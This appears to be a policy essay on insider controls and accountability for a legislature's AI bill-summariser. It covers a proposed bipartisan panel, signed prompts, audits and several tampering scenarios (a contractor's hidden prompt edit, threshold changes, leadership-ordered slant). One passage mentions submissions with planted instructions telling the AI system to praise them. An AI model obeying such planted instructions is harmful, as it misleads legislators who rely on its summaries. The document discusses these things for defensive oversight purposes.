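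In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's side of the network to find out how staff had got the drafts. Feinstein made the dispute public in March, and the CIA's director, John Brennan, denied that the agency had hacked into Senate computers. In July the CIA's inspector general reported that five employees (two lawyers and three IT staff) had improperly gained access to the committee's shared drive or caused others to do so. The three IT staff had not been candid with investigators. The inspector general also found no factual basis for the agency's complaint that Senate staff might have committed a crime.

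Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. A review board he appointed then recommended no discipline for the five because, it concluded, they had acted in an unusual situation without a clear agreement about who could look at what. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone on either side. The board's point about the agreement was reasonable, but the agency under investigation had run the network and chosen the board.

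CIA staff had to search the drive to work out what the committee had found. An AI assistant on the same network would have made this much easier, because its logs would contain the investigators' questions in order, with the documents used for each answer. An auditor needs the same logs to detect a slanted prompt, so a legislature cannot solve the problem by not keeping them.

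## Accountability and insider controls for a legislature's AI adviser

A legislature that gives its members an AI adviser has to write most of its own rules on who may change the system and who may read its logs. Laws that set such rules for government agencies often exempt legislatures or cover them only in part.

The United States has the widest exemption. The Administrative Procedure Act makes agencies consult the public on new rules, but the U.S. Code excludes Congress from its definition of an agency, and courts read this as excluding the whole legislative branch. So even if a software setting can be a rule, as Citron argues, the Act doesn't require the House of Representatives to consult the public on the settings of a summariser it runs. The Freedom of Information Act also excludes Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*,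 even some congressional records held by executive agencies fall outside it.

America First Legal, a conservative advocacy group, tested the exemption in March 2023 by requesting records from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO replied 14 months later that it follows the spirit of the Act voluntarily, and withheld the records on the grounds that they were part of its internal deliberations. In *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Government Accountability Office* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed that the Act does not apply to GAO and dismissed the case. The federal AI inventory and the 2025 order that lets suppliers disclose system prompts also cover only executive agencies, so a congressional office that wants to read its chatbot's prompt has to negotiate for it.

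Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers both Houses of Parliament. A journalist can ask the House of Commons about its 80% similarity setting, though the Speaker can block the answer by certifying that it would infringe parliamentary privilege, the rights that protect parliament's work from outside interference. The Act does not cover individual members, so it does not apply to a chatbot that an MP buys. Courts may not question proceedings in parliament. The Supreme Court held in 2010, in a case about members' expenses, that this rule does not protect every administrative act, but no court is known to have decided whether it protects an AI summary. The government's register of algorithmic tools covers departments but not parliament.

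The EU's rules on access to documents apply to the European Parliament, with exceptions for legal advice and for papers whose release would seriously undermine its decision-making. The AI Act also has no general exemption for parliaments. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to influence how people vote in elections and referendums, but not systems that advise members on a bill, so the Act's strictest duties would probably not apply when EPGenAI Hub summarises a bill.

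These exemptions are justified because a government that could inspect a parliament's files would have power over the body that is supposed to check it. But a legislature can adopt similar rules and enforce them itself. Congress did this with the Congressional Accountability Act of 1995, which applied several workplace laws to congressional offices and created an office inside the legislative branch to handle complaints.

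### What the parliamentary guidelines ask for

Few parliaments seem to have done the same for AI, and the World e-Parliament Report says accountability "remains largely unaddressed". According to Rey, the report recommends a policy on permitted uses, human review of the output, records of how staff use AI and, optionally, a formal certification. A parliament could do all of this without making any elected member accountable for a prompt.

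The IPU's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024), which staff from 11 parliaments helped to write, call for a governing board that approves AI policy and supervises every project, an ethics committee, and internal and external audits. Under the guidelines, staff should record the reasons for significant decisions and label AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version. The IPU also proposes three risk questionnaires for each new project, one before the board authorises it, one during development and one while the system is in use. If a risk becomes unacceptable, the parliament may have to withdraw the system.

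The IPU's *Security management* recommends least privilege, channels for reporting suspicious activity, a response plan written before any emergency, and a controlled trial of each software update. The IPU's *Introducing AI applications* notes that companies keep adding AI features to ordinary office software, often without making clear what the features do. It therefore advises parliaments to assess a supplier's data practices, put AI accountability into the contract and audit the features regularly.

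A group of scholars and parliamentary officials produced a second set of 40 guidelines the same year, *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze, 2024). Six of them cover governance and oversight, and the listed principles include the autonomy of the decision-maker "without manipulation".

Some of the IPU's advice fits a company better than a parliament. Its chapter on risk suggests transferring a risk to a third party, for example by outsourcing the service. That can work for a server failure, but if a parliament outsources its summariser, members still rely on the summaries when they vote. The guidelines also ask for legislative data without bias from party ideology. Removing ideology from a record of parliamentary debates would leave very little, so a more realistic aim is to include every party's views and label them by party.

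The larger problem is that the IPU's *Strategic actions towards AI governance* assigns approval of the AI policy, strategy and budget to senior leadership. That is normal in a ministry, but a parliament's leaders may belong to the majority party or owe it their jobs.

### Experts that legislatures already live with

Legislatures have long relied on unelected experts whose advice can help one party and hurt the other. In the US Congress, for example, the Senate parliamentarian advises on procedure, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost, and the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts bills for members.

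| | Senate parliamentarian | Director of the CBO | House legislative counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The Secretary of the Senate, in practice with the majority leader's approval | The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore, for four years | The Speaker |
| Who can remove | The same people, at any time | Either chamber, by resolution | The Speaker, at any time |
| Who can overrule | The presiding officer or a vote of the Senate | Congress can ignore an estimate, and the budget committees can use other assumptions | The member who asked for the draft |
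| Who sees the reasoning | Staff of both parties, who argue their case first | Everyone, in published estimates | Only that member, in confidence |

None of these offices is formally independent, since the majority can remove all three heads. Republican leaders had the parliamentarian Robert Dove dismissed in 2001, after he gave advice that made it harder to pass budget and tax bills with a simple majority. The experts' main protection is that other people notice when they are removed or overruled. Newspapers reported Dove's dismissal within days, and if the Senate wants to reject a parliamentarian's advice, it usually has to do so in open session.

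The closest parallel to a disputed prompt is a 2025 disagreement over the CBO's estimates for a tax bill. Senate Republicans wanted to extend tax cuts that were about to expire. The usual method compares a bill with existing law, under which the cuts would end, so extending them counts as a cost. The Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee instead chose a comparison that assumed the cuts would continue. The CBO published estimates on both bases. The bill added more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years on the usual basis and reduced them on the chairman's. The majority could choose which figure counted under the Senate's rules, but it could not keep the other from the public.

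An AI adviser's standing instructions should be as public as the Congressional Budget Office's methods, and members' questions to it should be as private as their requests to the legislative counsel. If the parties disagree about an instruction, both should be heard, as they are before the parliamentarian. The adviser would be harder to supervise than any of these offices because its failures can go unnoticed. A party knows when the parliamentarian rules against it, but if an AI summary leaves out the cost of a bill, the members disadvantaged by the omission may never find out. The checks therefore have to apply to the adviser's settings as well as its advice.

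### Who may change what

A parliament could combine these features in a small panel with equal numbers of majority and opposition members, chaired by a non-voting clerk. Each proposed change would go on a public list for five sitting days and then take effect unless a panel member objected. If one did, the panel would vote, and the change would need support from both sides. Urgent repairs could take effect at once, but would lapse after five sitting days unless they had gone through the same process.

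| Setting | Who may change it | Who must approve | What the parliament publishes | How others would notice a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Named engineers, who cannot release their own changes | A second engineer, then the panel's process | The full text, earlier versions and the reason for each change | The fingerprint (the code computed from the live prompt) no longer matches the published text |
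| Threshold | The official who owns it | Nobody within a range the panel has agreed, otherwise the panel | The value, and what falls just below it | The number of flagged items jumps |
| Document collection | Librarians | The head of the library, following the panel's list of source types | A list of documents, with restricted papers counted but not named | A fixed set of test questions gets different answers |
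| Model version | Named engineers | The panel, after a comparison of old and new | The version, the date and the comparison | The version number in the log changes |
| Logs | Nobody can edit them | The panel sets the date for deletion | The auditor's findings | The auditor's copy differs or has gaps |

Engineers, clerks and librarians would write the prompts, and most changes would probably go through without anyone objecting. The panel members' main job would be to read the list, which opposition members have a good reason to do carefully.

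No parliament is known to run the whole scheme, so the best test available is to work through some ways it could go wrong.

### A secret edit, a convenient cut-off and a new model

Suppose a contractor who maintains the bill summariser wants to add a line to the prompt: "Give the cost only if the sponsor's summary gives it." The contractor's account can submit changes but not release them, so the contractor edits the live text directly. The live system rejects the edit because the text no longer matches the signed version. If that check doesn't work, anyone who compares the live text's fingerprint with the signed version's can see that they differ. The log shows which account made the edit.

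All of this assumes that the contractor doesn't control the checks. If the contractor also runs the servers, it could alter the program that checks the signature and keep publishing the old fingerprint. A parliament can deal with this by passing every request through its own computer, which records the exact text that reaches the model. That record would also show any instructions that other parts of the software had added to the approved prompt, but not what a supplier had built into the model through training.

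The contractor could also submit the line openly and describe it as a way to keep summaries consistent. The technical controls would not stop it, so catching it would depend on a reader noticing what the line did. An opposition member who suspects that sponsors understate the costs of their bills would be more likely to notice than a second engineer from the same firm.

Changing a threshold can do similar damage without anyone hiding anything. Suppose a committee receives 3,000 submissions on a transport bill. Its software groups them by theme and reports every theme that appears in at least 2% of submissions, or 60. Staff find the resulting list of 40 themes too long, so they raise the threshold to 5%, or 150 submissions. The report then leaves out a complaint about bus ramps from 110 wheelchair users. The staff had permission to change the setting and a sensible reason for doing it.

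The agreed range would prevent this if the panel had allowed staff to choose a cut-off between 1% and 3%. Publishing the themes just below the cut-off would also prevent it, because the wheelchair users could see that theirs had narrowly missed. Signatures and logs would not, because they only show that an authorised person made the change. Staff are likely to treat the cut-off as formatting and forget to tell the panel about it, so the software should store it in the same signed file as the prompt, where nobody can change it without going through the process.

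Suppliers update their models whether or not a parliament is ready. The best defence is a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of a replacement, so that the panel can compare the two before switching. Suppose staff run 200 past bills through both versions with the same prompt. The old version mentions the bill's cost in 120 summaries and the new one in 104. The new version omits the cost from 24 summaries that previously included it and adds it to eight that did not. If the two versions were equally likely to mention the cost, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

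The staff can then add a line to the prompt requiring each summary to state the bill's cost, and run the 200 bills again. They should also read some of the summaries, because the new version may have dropped something nobody thought to count.

This takes time, which a parliament does not have if its provider switches off a model at short notice. The IPU advises parliaments to plan for disrupted access and to make it easy to move their work to another supplier. A parliament could keep a second, tested model in reserve, even a weaker one, or accept that members will read the official notes for a few weeks. Either would be better than giving members an untested replacement. Updates to office software need the same caution, since a new "summarise" button in a word processor can give every member an adviser that no one has approved.

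### When the majority's leaders give the order

Suppose the Speaker's office tells the chamber's IT director to change the prompt so that summaries "lead with the benefits and keep financial detail brief". An engineer writes the line and another approves it, and both are authorised to do so. The release system signs the change and the log records it accurately. In the before-and-after test, fewer summaries mention the cost. The IT director sends the result to the Speaker's office, which is satisfied with it.

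A legislature's AI adviser can produce slanted summaries even when every insider control works, if the institution ordered the slant. These controls protect an institution's decisions from people who would go around them, so they cannot help when the decision itself is the problem. An engineer could refuse or complain, but the complaint would go to the people who gave the order.

The change has to get past someone the leadership does not control. Under the scheme above, the line would appear on the public list, an opposition member would object, and the old prompt would stay in place. The leaders could still use their majority to abolish the panel, since most chambers can change their own rules by a simple vote. But they would have to do it in public and explain why, which is harder than phoning the IT director. Some countries give minorities rights that a simple majority cannot remove. Germany's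 constitution lets a quarter of the members of the Bundestag force an inquiry, and a constitution could also protect a smaller right to inspect prompts.

An outside auditor is the other possibility, particularly for leaders who tamper with the system without listing the change. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Congress made GAO's head hard to dismiss. The president chooses from at least three names proposed by a congressional commission, and only impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress can end the 15-year term early. GAO gives equal priority to requests from a committee's chair and its senior minority member. In Britain, the House of Commons appoints the head of the National Audit Office for ten years, and the motion needs the agreement of the Public Accounts Committee's chair, who comes from the opposition.

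These bodies have weaknesses as auditors of an AI adviser. GAO's recommendations do not bind the executive, and they would hardly bind Congress, which GAO works for and which sets its budget. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting that budget by about half, although the final law kept it level. GAO also does not have to disclose its records, so the chamber's rules would need to require it to publish its findings on the adviser. Auditors of public spending may have few staff who can judge a prompt, though they could hire some.

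A simpler protection, which needs no agreement between the parties, would be to let each party group run its own summariser on the same platform, with its own prompt, and compare the results with the official summary. The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* already calls for fair access to AI resources across the whole parliament. The majority's slant would then be one of several, as the chairman's tax figure was. Party prompts will also be slanted, probably more than the official one, but members will know whose summary they are reading. Independent members and very small parties would still depend on the official summary, so this works better as an addition to the panel than as a replacement.

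Neither the panel nor party prompts would help if the main parties wanted the same thing left out. Both might be happy with a summary that never mentions members' own pay or the interests of a shared donor. Outside readers are the only check on that, which is a reason to publish the prompt rather than show it only to the panel.

### Objections

The parties might never agree on a prompt. Even an agreed text can lead to long negotiations over whether summaries should say "tax relief" or "tax cuts", and an opposition that dislikes AI summaries altogether could object to every improvement. Leaving the old version in place reduces the damage but favours whoever prefers it. A better rule for lasting disagreements would be to show both wordings. If the opposition wants costs first and the majority wants benefits first, members would get two short, labelled summaries. An objector would then have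 to propose an alternative, which is more work than saying no. A parliament with eight parties would need to require a minimum level of support for each extra summary, or members could get eight summaries.

Confidentiality is a more serious difficulty, because the logs an auditor needs also contain members' questions. The legislature should therefore keep two logs. One records changes to the adviser's settings and goes straight to the auditor. The other records questions and answers, belongs to the member who asked, and is deleted after a short period. The auditor can test the adviser with its own questions and with public bills, without reading members' questions. These tests would miss a slant that affects only one member's account, so members need the right to give the auditor their own log if they suspect a slant.

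A supplier may also want to keep its prompt secret. A parliament can refuse to buy on those terms, but a small one may have little choice. It should at least insist that the panel and the auditor can read the prompt in confidence and that the public gets the fingerprint.

Publishing the prompt would let people write for it. If lobbyists know that the summariser of submissions picks out objections with figures attached, they will include more figures. Congress has plenty of experience of such gaming. The CBO's estimates usually cover ten years, and in 2017 Republicans wrote their tax law so that most of the cuts for individuals expired after 2025, which kept its official cost down. The CBO's method encouraged this, but critics could point it out straight away because the method was public. Some gaming is even welcome. If a minister puts the cost on page one because the summariser is set to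 extract it from there, the bill becomes easier to read.

A submission with planted instructions telling the AI system to praise it is an attack rather than an attempt to meet the criteria. A parliament could show the part of its software that detects such instructions only to the panel and the auditor, and publish the rest.

Small parliaments would struggle to run these controls. Officials at the Rome meeting named a shortage of skilled people, ahead of a shortage of money, as the main barrier for parliaments in smaller and developing countries. AGORA's *Cybersecurity for parliaments* describes parliaments as high-value targets with comparatively few resources for security. A chamber with three IT staff cannot manage signed releases, a second model, monthly audits and a panel secretariat.

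### Where a small parliament should start

The cheapest useful measure is to name one official for each AI tool to keep a copy of its prompt, thresholds, model version and list of sources. The IPU reports that responsibilities without a named owner tend to get lost. The official doesn't need to be an engineer, but does need the right to ask the supplier for these details and to be told when they change. If the supplier refuses, the parliament finds out before a crisis that it can't get this information.

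The official should then give everyone who can change the system, including the supplier's staff, their own account and close the shared ones. This takes an afternoon with most products.

Next, the parliament should publish the prompt and email every party group whenever it changes. Of the measures here, this does the most for the least money, because it needs no new committee and party groups already have a motive to check the changes. It is also the only one that would hinder leaders who wanted to slant the adviser, provided that the official sends the email even when those leaders would prefer otherwise. Writing that duty into the chamber's rules would make it easier for the official to insist.

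The fourth measure is a small test before each change. Staff run the same 30 past bills through the old and new settings and compare each pair of summaries, which takes two and a half hours at five minutes a pair. A test of this size finds only large shifts. For example, if no summaries gained a mention of the bill's cost, at least six of the 30 would have to lose it before chance became an unlikely explanation. Staff should therefore give more weight to what they read than to the number of summaries that changed.

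Contract terms can wait until the next purchase or renewal, when the parliament should ask for a fixed model version, notice of changes and access to the full prompt. Signed releases, fingerprints and a formal panel can come later still, perhaps shared with other parliaments that use the same product. Until the first four measures are in place, a small parliament would do better to use AI for transcription, which is easy to check, and leave bill summaries to its clerks.
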